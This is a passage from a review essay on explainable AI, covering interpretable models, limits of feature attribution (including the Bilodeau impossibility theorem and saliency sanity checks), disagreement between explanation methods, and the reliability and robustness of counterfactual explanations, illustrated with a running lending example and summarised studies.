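Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions the law could ban black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Companies that charge for each prediction would have reason to resist both rules. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, also want policymakers to distinguish readable models from black boxes with explanations attached. However, they run an AI company and use the paper to showcase their own technique.

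### Testing instead of explaining

In a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current approaches to explainable AI in healthcare a "false hope". *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises the argument that explanations may be useful for studying how a model behaves in general, but that a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient makes sense, and relies on intuition instead. If a heat map highlights a kidney, for example, the doctor sees a kidney, but the network may be responding to something else in the same place.

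Ghassemi had already argued in a 2020 talk that doctors mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because of the population it was trained on. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she would use explanations to audit models for bias, but feared they would make doctors trust mistaken advice.

If explanations can't earn the public's trust in AI, testing might. Researchers could randomly assign patients to care with or without a medical AI system, then compare their health. Doctors already prescribe drugs that have passed such trials even when nobody knows how the drugs work. *Trust in AI* (2022) points out that doctors also trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and quotes a warning that a doctor who refuses to use black boxes will be left with a "stethoscope and little else".

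Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace trials, but think the two can be used together. Trials are slow and expensive, their participants often differ from ordinary patients, and their results go out of date. An explanation might expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They also think the kidney problem applies mainly to images. If an explanation singles out a patient's glucose level, a doctor knows what that means and can judge whether it is a sensible reason. As for drugs, they reply that medicine requires more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that somebody has to control.

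Test results can also mislead. Rudin and colleagues describe a model used in fertility treatment whose reported performance was too high because the test included many obvious cases. For example, if 800 of 1,000 test cases are obvious, a model could get all of those right and only half of the other 200, and still score 90% overall. It would do no better than a coin flip on the cases where doctors need help.

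Even an accurately reported average is of little use to a refused applicant. If a lender's model is right about 95% of applicants, the applicant still can't tell whether they are among the other 5%. And if the lender recorded their savings as 5 thousand instead of 25 thousand, no test of the model will reveal the error. An explanation of the applicant's own case might. EU law gives applicants a right to such an explanation, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that India has no equivalent.

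### Audits, penalties and appeals

An applicant whose record contains an error needs someone with the power to correct it, and an explanation alone doesn't provide that. This is one reason to base trust on institutions.

Knowles and Richards think the public can judge AI only as an institution, and they draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens to describe how trust in institutions works. A hospital patient trusts a stranger in a white coat partly because of what the coat signifies. This trust can collapse if rule-breakers go unpunished, or if officials have too little power or no checks on it. Knowles and Richards attribute public distrust of AI to weak regulation, and think it has little to do with people not understanding the technology. They want AI companies to keep documentation that outside auditors can examine.

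Atf and Lewis describe a study in Vienna that fits this view. Residents helped create a digital tool that showed them their carbon footprints. They appreciated the detailed explanations of the calculations, but the explanations had little effect on whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company. However, the stakes were low, and this kind of trust would be the same even if the researchers had made a mistake in the calculations.

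An institution's backing is unlikely to make people trust AI if they don't trust the institution. According to *Conditional Values* (2026), research on public attitudes often assumes that people who trust institutions are more likely to trust AI. If that assumption is right, institutional backing would help little where people distrust their government. Auditors also need ways to examine a model, and these may include explanations, so an institution's experts may still have to judge explanations even if the public doesn't.

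### Reasons that a lender can defend

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that technical explanations on their own are a "regulatory fiction", because they let a company comply with the law on paper without telling customers anything they can use. A loan applicant might learn that being 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal, or that the lender would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant can't become younger, although Górski accepts that evidence of age discrimination could help them in court.

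Górski distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from the reasons that justify it. People expect a judge to justify a ruling with the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them to the outcome, not with a report of which neurons fired. Górski wants lenders to justify refusals in the same way, including why the data they used was relevant. A bank that only cites a credit agency's score hasn't justified its refusal, just as a court wouldn't justify a ruling by saying only that an expert witness had decided the case.

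On Górski's reading, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive gives this proposal a legal basis. The directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). When a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation and a review of the decision. Górski argues that this right displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for credit scoring. If so, applicants can use the directive even when a loan officer refused them after seeing a score, however the dispute over when Article 86 takes effect is resolved.

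The proposal's weakness is that a justification can be persuasive but unrelated to the decision. The lender's false letter about eight months in the present job, for example, would read well as a justification. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice required an account of the procedure actually applied, so a lender could not rely on reasons it composed afterwards. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, but warns that the models sometimes make things up. These justifications would also repeat any errors in the explanations. A judge's written reasons are valuable partly because a higher court can reject them, and a lender's reasons would need a similar check.

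### How well people understand human deciders

The comparison with judges raises the question of how well people understand human decisions. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reports three experiments, each with about 400 online participants. Participants considered either a person or an algorithm assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending, a job applicant's video interview or a medical scan. Half immediately rated their understanding of the process from 1 to 7. The other half first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to make people notice what they don't know.

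| Decider | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing job applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Participants thought they understood the human decision-makers much better than the algorithms, but most of that difference disappeared once they had to explain the decisions. Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does much the same. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge the risk of reoffending, and others that it is very difficult. After explaining, the first group lowered the ratings of their understanding by 1.38 points for a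 judge and 0.72 for an algorithm. In the second group, the drop was no larger for the judge than for the algorithm. In another experiment, on recruiting, the illusion of understanding led people to trust human decisions more.

Bonezzi and colleagues ask whether society holds algorithms to an unfairly high standard of transparency, especially when they are more accurate than the people they replace. The results could equally support demanding better reasons from judges and recruiters. The participants also had no information about how the algorithms or the people made decisions, so the experiments can't show whether a good explanation of the algorithm would have made them trust it as much as a person.

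## Do feature attributions describe the model faithfully?

The lender's points formula adds up its inputs, but in most models that people need explained, the inputs interact and the output rises and falls unevenly as they change. An attribution for such a model can meet all of Shapley's requirements and still mislead someone who wants to know how the model would treat a slightly different application.

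### Two small cases

Suppose a lender approves only people who have both a good income and a clean payment record. An applicant has neither, and the baseline is an applicant with both. If approval is 1 and refusal is 0, the attributions have to add up to −1.

Shapley's method switches the baseline applicant's details to the refused applicant's, one at a time. If income switches first, the output drops from 1 to 0 and switching the record makes no further difference, so income gets −1 and the record gets 0. In the opposite order, the record gets −1 and income gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each gets −0.5. The applicant could easily take this to mean that fixing one problem would get them halfway to a loan, but fixing either one alone changes nothing.

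A lenient lender, who approves anyone with a good income or a clean record, would also refuse this applicant. For this lender, switching income first leaves the output at 1, and then switching the record lowers it to 0. The average for each feature is again −0.5.

| | Strict lender | Lenient lender |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to income | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Attribution to payment record | −0.5 | −0.5 |
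| Decision if only income improves | Refusal | Approval |
| Decision if only the record improves | Refusal | Approval |

Nobody could tell from the attributions which lender they were dealing with.

The same thing can happen with a single input. Suppose two models score people on income alone, and an applicant who earns 40 thousand is compared with a baseline applicant who earns 50 thousand. In one model, the score equals the income in thousands. In the other, the score falls by 1 for each extra thousand between 35 and 45, then rises by 3 for each extra thousand up to 50.

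| Income | Straight model | Bent model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (applicant) | 40 | 40 |
| 45 | 45 | 35 |
| 50 (baseline) | 50 | 50 |

Under both models the applicant scores 10 below the baseline, and income is the only feature, so its attribution is −10. The integrated gradients method also gives −10 for both, because the bent model's slope is 3 over half of the 10 thousand between the applicant and the baseline and −1 over the other half, which averages 1. Yet a raise of 5 thousand would lift the applicant's score to 45 under the straight model and cut it to 35 under the bent one.

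### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every attribution method with two common properties.

- A method is complete if the attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

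SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Together, the properties fix the attributions for any model of the form f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). Feature j must get

fⱼ(xⱼ) − the average of fⱼ over the baseline.

This expression depends on the model's output at the applicant's value and at the baseline, but not on its output at values close to the applicant's. So we can choose any behaviour near the applicant and still produce any attribution by bending the function further away. In the bent model, income gets −10 because the score at the baseline is 50. If that score were 40 or 30, income would get 0 or +10 respectively. A small raise would have the same effect on the applicant's score in all three versions.

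Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's problem as a hypothesis test. Suppose someone wants to know whether a small raise would increase the score. The null hypothesis is that it would, and the alternative is that it would lower it. The user sees only the attributions and can apply any rule to them, including one that involves tossing a coin. The rule's specificity is the chance that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the chance that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Both figures refer to the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem is that

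specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The proof uses a rising model and a falling model with the same attributions, so the rule must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability, h, for both. It is right about the rising model with probability 1 − h and about the falling model with probability h, so the two guaranteed rates can't add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin without looking at the attributions gives rates of 0.5 and 0.5, which also add up to 1, and in this sense the rule is "no better than random guessing".

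The theorem concerns what a user can guarantee, so it does not imply that attributions mislead people half the time in practice. But the failures also occur in models that aren't contrived. Bilodeau and colleagues considered simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

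### Tests on eight datasets

They then tested neural networks trained on real data. Five datasets were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three contained small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and drew 20 test cases. To establish the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in each direction and recorded the network's output. They used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

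SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, probably because they depend on the model's behaviour near the case rather than on a distant baseline. On images, every method was close to guessing, but this may matter less because the test treated each pixel as a separate feature, and few people read a heat map one pixel at a time.

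### Which models escape

The theorem applies to any family of models flexible enough to include lines with a few bends, which covers neural networks of reasonable size. It does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere, so it does not affect the attributions for the lender's points formula. Limiting how steeply a model's output can change does not avoid the problem, because two models with only gentle bends can still have the same attributions.

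A lender could constrain its model so that the score never falls as income rises. That would rule out the bent model, but it wouldn't distinguish the strict lender from the lenient one, since neither lowers an applicant's score for a higher income or a cleaner record.

A plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to very small changes in a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients can't guarantee this, because their results depend on the baseline.

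*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when features carry nearly the same information. If a lender records both salary and take-home pay, two equally accurate models might rely on different ones. The faithful ranking would then differ between the models, so any single ranking used for both would be wrong about one of them. The lender can avoid the conflict by leaving the two features tied, but then the ranking is incomplete. A lender that retrains its model every year could therefore give the same applicant a different main reason each time, even if its decisions stayed the same.

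### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model to find out. For example, someone who wants to know whether a small raise would help can run the model with incomes of 41, 42 and so on. This test would immediately expose the bent model.

They work out how many runs it takes to find out whether the output reacts to a feature at all. If the tester picks n values of the feature at random, the chance of catching a real reaction is

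1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the width of the range tested and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs catch a reaction 92% of the time. The cost grows very quickly when several features have to change together. To check whether a network reacts to a watermark of ten pixels, with the same settings, the tester needs roughly 20,000 runs for a 90% chance.

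A bank can afford 20,000 runs, but a refused applicant has no access to the model and can't do even five.

### Heat maps of a random network

Researchers had doubts about heat maps well before the theorem. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change a great deal in both tests.

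Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. They also looked very like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. A map that traces a bird's outline therefore looks sensible even if the network has learned nothing about birds.

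Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The bird remained visible in the attribution map after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost at once. The values depended on what the network had learned, though a person looking at the map might not have noticed the difference.

In the experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, sharpened maps from Guided Grad-CAM helped crowd workers recognise the more accurate of two networks. That result is now hard to interpret because the two networks had different architectures, and architecture affects such maps even when the weights are random. The workers may have been responding to the difference in architecture rather than to anything the networks had learned.

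*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both yield maps of that object because there is little else to highlight. The paper instead uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passes this modified test, so its earlier failure may be partly due to the choice of pictures.

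### Disagreement between methods

A developer who doubts one attribution method can try another, but the second may give a different answer. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

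The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on data about criminal defendants, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several cases, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for several noisy copies of the image, had almost no correlation across pixels (0.001).

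Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Two attribution methods can disagree and both be correct, because they can measure different things. In the lender's points formula, the gradients measure how much the score changes per unit of each feature. They are 1 for income, 2 for savings and −3 for debt, so they rank debt first and income last. The attributions measure how many points each feature adds or removes compared with a blank application. They are +40, +10 and −30, so they rank income first. Krishna and colleagues similarly found that plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad but poorly with integrated gradients. Someone who receives two lists, both headed "most important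 features", can't tell that they measure different things.

### Measurements from 2026

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's output changes as it should when the input changes, which is useful when nobody knows the correct output. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied it to SHAP and LIME. If one feature has a larger attribution than another, changing it by the same amount should move the prediction more. They trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on red wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best.

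| | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between attribution and effect on the prediction | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Cases where the top feature failed to have more effect than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Low-attribution features that still had a noticeable effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |

Random attributions would have a rank correlation of about zero, so both methods did better than chance. They did much worse on the wine data, which has 11 correlated chemical measurements. The sizes of the attributions were less reliable than their order. The ratio between SHAP's top two attributions did not match the ratio between the two features' effects in 51% of house-price cases and 70% of wine cases.

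Spieker and colleagues caution that a failed test doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. Their tests change one feature at a time, and an explanation of the strict lender's decision would fail such a test even if its Shapley values were exactly correct.

Attributions also depend on how developers encode the inputs. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model to predict from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Without retraining the model, Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, using three, five or ten bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people examined. But for 45% to 94% of them, depending on the bands, the predicted class stayed the same while the SHAP attribution to age changed by more than the method's random variation would normally explain.

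The largest typical shift was only about 5% of the total attribution, and the top three features usually stayed the same. Patel also proves that explaining the model with banded ages is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person whose age is the midpoint of the band, against a baseline rounded in the same way. SHAP's attributions were therefore correct, but for a different comparison. A lender that lists only its main reasons would be little affected, but one that tells applicants how much their age counted could give a different figure because of rounding alone.

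LIME's attributions changed less, but they were about five times noisier than SHAP's when Patel reran the same explanation. For four of the six ways of banding age, the effect was no larger than this noise.

A company can introduce further errors when it uses a language model to put the attributions into words. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave five language models the top three SHAP features for 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education. The models described the direction of a feature's influence correctly between 71% (GPT-4o mini) and 99% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the time, and its rank between 73% and 92% of the time. None of the five was among the strongest models available by late 2026, and the better ones made far fewer mistakes, so these error rates should fall.

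In 86% of the errors about direction, the language model presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". For example, in an old set of German loan data, having no checking account counted in applicants' favour, which is counterintuitive, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly. In data on Saudi employees, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 70% of men but only 37% of women. More of the women had one to five years' experience, which counted in their favour but which GPT-4o mini usually described as a drawback.

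These mistakes are fairly easy to catch because the correct values are available. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from a draft, compares them with the SHAP table and sends back corrections. These corrections can make the prose match the attributions, but they don't fix an attribution that is itself misleading.

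### Why tests of faithfulness conflict

Researchers have no agreed test of which attribution is most faithful, and the several existing tests give conflicting results. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and an output of 20, then apply three established tests to three explanations of that output. The first column below measures how badly the attributions predict the effect of removing each feature alone. The other columns use only the two features that each explanation ranks highest.

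| Top two features | Prediction error (lower is better) | Output lost if only these two remain (lower is better) | Output lost if these two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Second and third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the tests is faulty. A list of attributions can be read in several ways. A reader could take it as a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, as a set of features that is enough to support the output, or as a set that the output requires. An explanation can be accurate on one reading and inaccurate on another, so someone has to decide which reading matters.

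The bank procedure they examine came from researchers at Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their risk scores among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A missed payment adds 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley's method splits the 4 points equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice that lists only the two largest reasons names the missed payment and the recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had recorded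 the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

For the strict lender, Shapley's method works better than ranking each factor by how much the score would improve if only that factor changed, because it reports both income and the payment record. Improving either one alone achieves nothing, so the ranking would credit neither, although together they are the entire reason for the refusal.

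Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of a notice determines what kind of reference applicant to use. The notice should explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, so the reference applicant should be someone close to the pass mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses an applicant with much more favourable figures. Shanklin and colleagues don't think the law settles how to divide responsibility for a refusal among factors that interact.

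The way a test removes words can also affect its result. *ICE* (2026) measures the faithfulness of attributions for language models with two removal methods. On short texts, simple deletion made the attributions look more faithful than the other method did, but for most of the models the reverse was true on long texts. In tests on three language models, the paper also finds essentially no correlation between how well an explanation matched human judgement and how faithful it was. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against treating a convincing explanation as a faithful one.

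### What an attribution claims

Defenders of feature attribution can accept all of this mathematics and still argue that people misread an attribution when they treat it as a forecast. An attribution divides the difference between two outputs among the features. Either of the applicant's two faults would have been enough for the strict lender to refuse, so it is reasonable to assign them equal responsibility. On this view, the −0.5 is correct and was never meant to show what would happen if the applicant fixed one fault. *The Attribution Impossibility* makes a similar argument, stressing that SHAP "correctly computes Shapley values for each model".

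The reply is right about the calculation. The marginal version of SHAP, computed exactly, always gives zero to a feature that the model never uses, so a nonzero attribution shows that the model uses the feature somewhere. But a zero attribution doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. If the bent model's score at the baseline were 40, income would get an attribution of zero even though it was the model's only input. Attributions are therefore better evidence that a model relies on something it shouldn't than that it doesn't. Patel notes earlier research showing that a biased model can be built so that both LIME and SHAP give innocent-looking explanations of it.

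The reply is weaker as a defence of how people use attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that Liu and colleagues published in *Nature*. The study treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results. The theorem shows that this inference is not valid in general. If experienced researchers can make this mistake, a warning in the small print of a refusal letter is unlikely to stop loan applicants from making it.

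Another response is to build explanations that make a definite claim. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give the example of an approved applicant who learns that two facts mattered, an income of at least 65 thousand and debt payments of at most 30% of income. The explanation comes with an error rate of 2%, meaning that the model would refuse 2% of applicants who meet both conditions. A regulator with access to the model could check this figure by running the model on such applicants. The paper also extends the idea to short lists of weighted features, which must reproduce the model's output exactly for the case at hand. LIME consistently failed to do this in their tests. Finding the best such list for a neural network is too hard to do exactly, but they prove limits on the error of their approximations.

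## Do counterfactual explanations give true and lasting answers?

A lender can check a counterfactual explanation by running its model on the altered application, but this confirms the explanation only for the model in use that day. The applicant needs advice that will still hold after months of saving and will lead to a loan they want.

### Many true answers

An income of 70, savings of 20 or no debt would each have been enough, so the lender can tell the truth and still steer the applicant by choosing which to mention. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones. Roughly, a sufficient reason is a change that would alter the outcome, and a necessary reason is a change without which the outcome would stay the same. Sufficient reasons always exist, but there can be very many. Necessary reasons are more informative but may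 not exist, and our applicant has none because no single feature has to change.

The lender also chooses which outcome to explain. Suppose it charges 15% interest to people who score 50 and 8% to people who score 80. With savings of 20, our applicant would get the 15% loan. If they also had no debt, they would get the 8% loan. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that a borrower who is told only how to get the more expensive loan may conclude that no better rate exists. They add that a lender could pick whichever target rate earns it the most.

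### Cases the model has hardly seen

A counterfactual describes somebody who may resemble nobody in the lender's records. Suppose that past applicants all saved a fifth of their income. For these people, the lender's formula gives exactly the same scores as a simpler one that ignores savings:

score = 1.4 × income − 3 × debt.

| | Original formula | Simpler formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 55 | 55 |
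| Our applicant | 20 | 26 |
| Our applicant with savings of 20 | **50** | **26** |
| Our applicant with no debt | 50 | 56 |
| Our applicant with an income of 70 | 50 | 68 |

The records can't show which formula is better, because they contain nobody who earns 40 thousand and has saved 20 thousand. If the lender uses the original formula, the advice to save is true, but only because of an arbitrary choice between two equally accurate models. If the lender retrains its model next year and gets the simpler formula, an applicant who has spent the year saving will be refused again. Clearing the debt would have worked under either formula.

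### A better score without a better borrower

Our applicant could also borrow 15 thousand from an aunt, put it in a savings account, apply for the loan and then give the money back. If the lender records only debts to banks, the score rises to 50, but the applicant is no more likely to repay the loan. Barocas and colleagues treat such gaming as one case of the wider problem that people can often change a feature in ways the lender didn't have in mind.

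People with savings may repay more reliably because they are careful with money, and someone who saves only to satisfy the lender doesn't necessarily become careful. If many applicants follow advice to save more, even if none of them is trying to game the model, savings will predict repayment less well. The lender will then have to retrain its model, which may give savings less weight.

### The hidden assumptions

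Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions behind both counterfactuals and the lists of principal reasons in American refusal letters.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action | Someone told to earn more could ask for a raise, work longer hours or change jobs, with different effects on their other features |
| The training data show how to compare features | One lender's data may equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000 |
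| The explanation needn't consider the rest of the person's life | Staying in a job to please a lender could mean giving up a new job with better health insurance |
| The model is stable, moves in one direction and has only two outcomes | A model may favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so somebody who waits too long fails |

An explanation can also cause trouble by what it omits, such as a warning that changing jobs will count against the applicant.

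A lender could give better advice if it knew about each applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to respect their autonomy. They compare the applicant to a client who gives a lawyer private information and follows advice the client can't fully assess. Few people would say the client has lost autonomy, but a lawyer has a legal duty to act in the client's interests and a lender does not. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for lenders, and say that lenders should at least disclose how they generate their explanations.

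### Advice that survives retraining

One solution to retraining is for the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. Barocas and colleagues note that Wachter and colleagues wanted this. The lender would then bear the risk, and might have to lend to people who its newer model predicts will default.

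The technical solution, called robust recourse, is to look for advice that a whole range of future models would accept. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, start from the set of models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. They approximate this set by an ellipsoid, a region around the best model's weights, and require the advice to work for every model inside it. For a model that adds up weighted features, the requirement is

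θ·x′ − √(2ε × x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t.

- θ·x′ is the current model's score for the suggested input x′.
- t is the pass mark.
- ε is how much worse than the best model another model may fit the data and still count.
- H records how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from the best ones.

The square root is a safety margin. It tends to be large for unusual combinations of features, where models that fit equally well can disagree. If the margin for our applicant's savings were 8 points, the advice would be to save 24 thousand instead of 20 thousand. For neural networks, the method varies only the weights of the last layer, so the guarantee doesn't cover a network whose earlier layers have also changed.

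Most robust counterfactual methods define a changed model in their own way, and their designers usually test them against that definition. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) compared six robust methods and two ordinary ones under the same conditions. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network. Some versions had slightly different weights, while others were retrained on different data, from a new random starting point or with a new architecture.

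Small random changes to a network's weights altered 0.95% of its predictions on average, while retraining on a resampled dataset altered 4.9%. A guarantee that a counterfactual will survive small weight changes therefore gives little assurance that it will survive retraining. On breast cancer data, counterfactuals from APΔS, a method with such a guarantee, still worked for 94% of the networks with slightly altered weights but only 11% of those retrained from a new starting point. For the ordinary search that Wachter and colleagues proposed, the figures were 96% and 50%.

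Another method, RobX, moves each counterfactual towards a real training case that the model classifies stably. Its counterfactuals survived at least 99.4% of the time in every test, but they generally required larger changes. APΔS always gave the nearest counterfactuals, and the stricter of two RobX settings always gave the most distant. On home-equity credit data, the stricter setting required changes over 40% larger than the other setting, though the two were about equally robust.

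Other researchers are trying to limit the extra effort that robustness demands of applicants. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) considers more restricted changes to the model, to find out how much of that effort is necessary. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the developer set the minimum average probability of approval across a group of plausible models. Unlike a legal promise, robust recourse gives the applicant more certainty only if they save more than the current model requires. The applicant may still fail if the lender raises the pass mark by more than the safety margin.

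### Office plants and penthouses

People may draw the wrong conclusion from a true counterfactual even if the model never changes. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree. Others are irrelevant, such as owning an office plant, or are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse.

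The researchers divided the participants into three groups. The first heard nothing about AI. The second learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also saw a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how well each factor predicted salary and whether they would recommend that Tom change it in the hope of earning more.

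People who saw the counterfactuals gave significantly higher ratings for recommending the changes than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Their ratings of the factors as predictors were not significantly higher than the second group's (p = 0.36). This suggests that they mistook a fact about the AI system for a fact about what causes higher pay. The difference in recommendation ratings was not significant for the degree or the choice between public and private sector, which people were already inclined to recommend.

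In a second experiment, with 271 participants, half of each group also read a warning that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor correlated with higher salary doesn't necessarily cause it. For people who saw counterfactuals, the warning also included a statement that the explanations described those correlations. The warning significantly reduced recommendation ratings in this group (p = 0.01), to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. However, the first experiment's effect was fairly small, and participants saw the warning again just before answering. A warning that a refused applicant reads once, months before acting, may not work as well.

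### What people count as good advice

Developers usually evaluate counterfactuals with automatic measures, such as how many features change and by how much. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these measures with the judgements of 167 people. Participants rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as plausibility, sufficient detail and satisfaction.

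Only one measure, the trust score, correlated significantly with people's overall ratings, and the correlation was modest (r = 0.31). The trust score compares how close the altered case is to known examples of its new class and to examples of other classes. The other six measures had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1, and combining the measures didn't reliably predict the ratings either. Results also differed by topic, and Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but fuller explanations for obesity. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, though, the study could easily have missed weaker relationships.

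In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) had people choose between two ways to get a refused loan approved. In a pilot, 20 participants picked the nearer counterfactual about 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They disagreed about which changes were hard. One person, for example, would rather have moved from a private-sector job to a government one than ask for a smaller loan.

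The researchers then interviewed 41 people twice. From 25 choices in the first interview, they estimated how hard each person found it to change each feature. They used these estimates as weights wᵢ in the distance

Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ.

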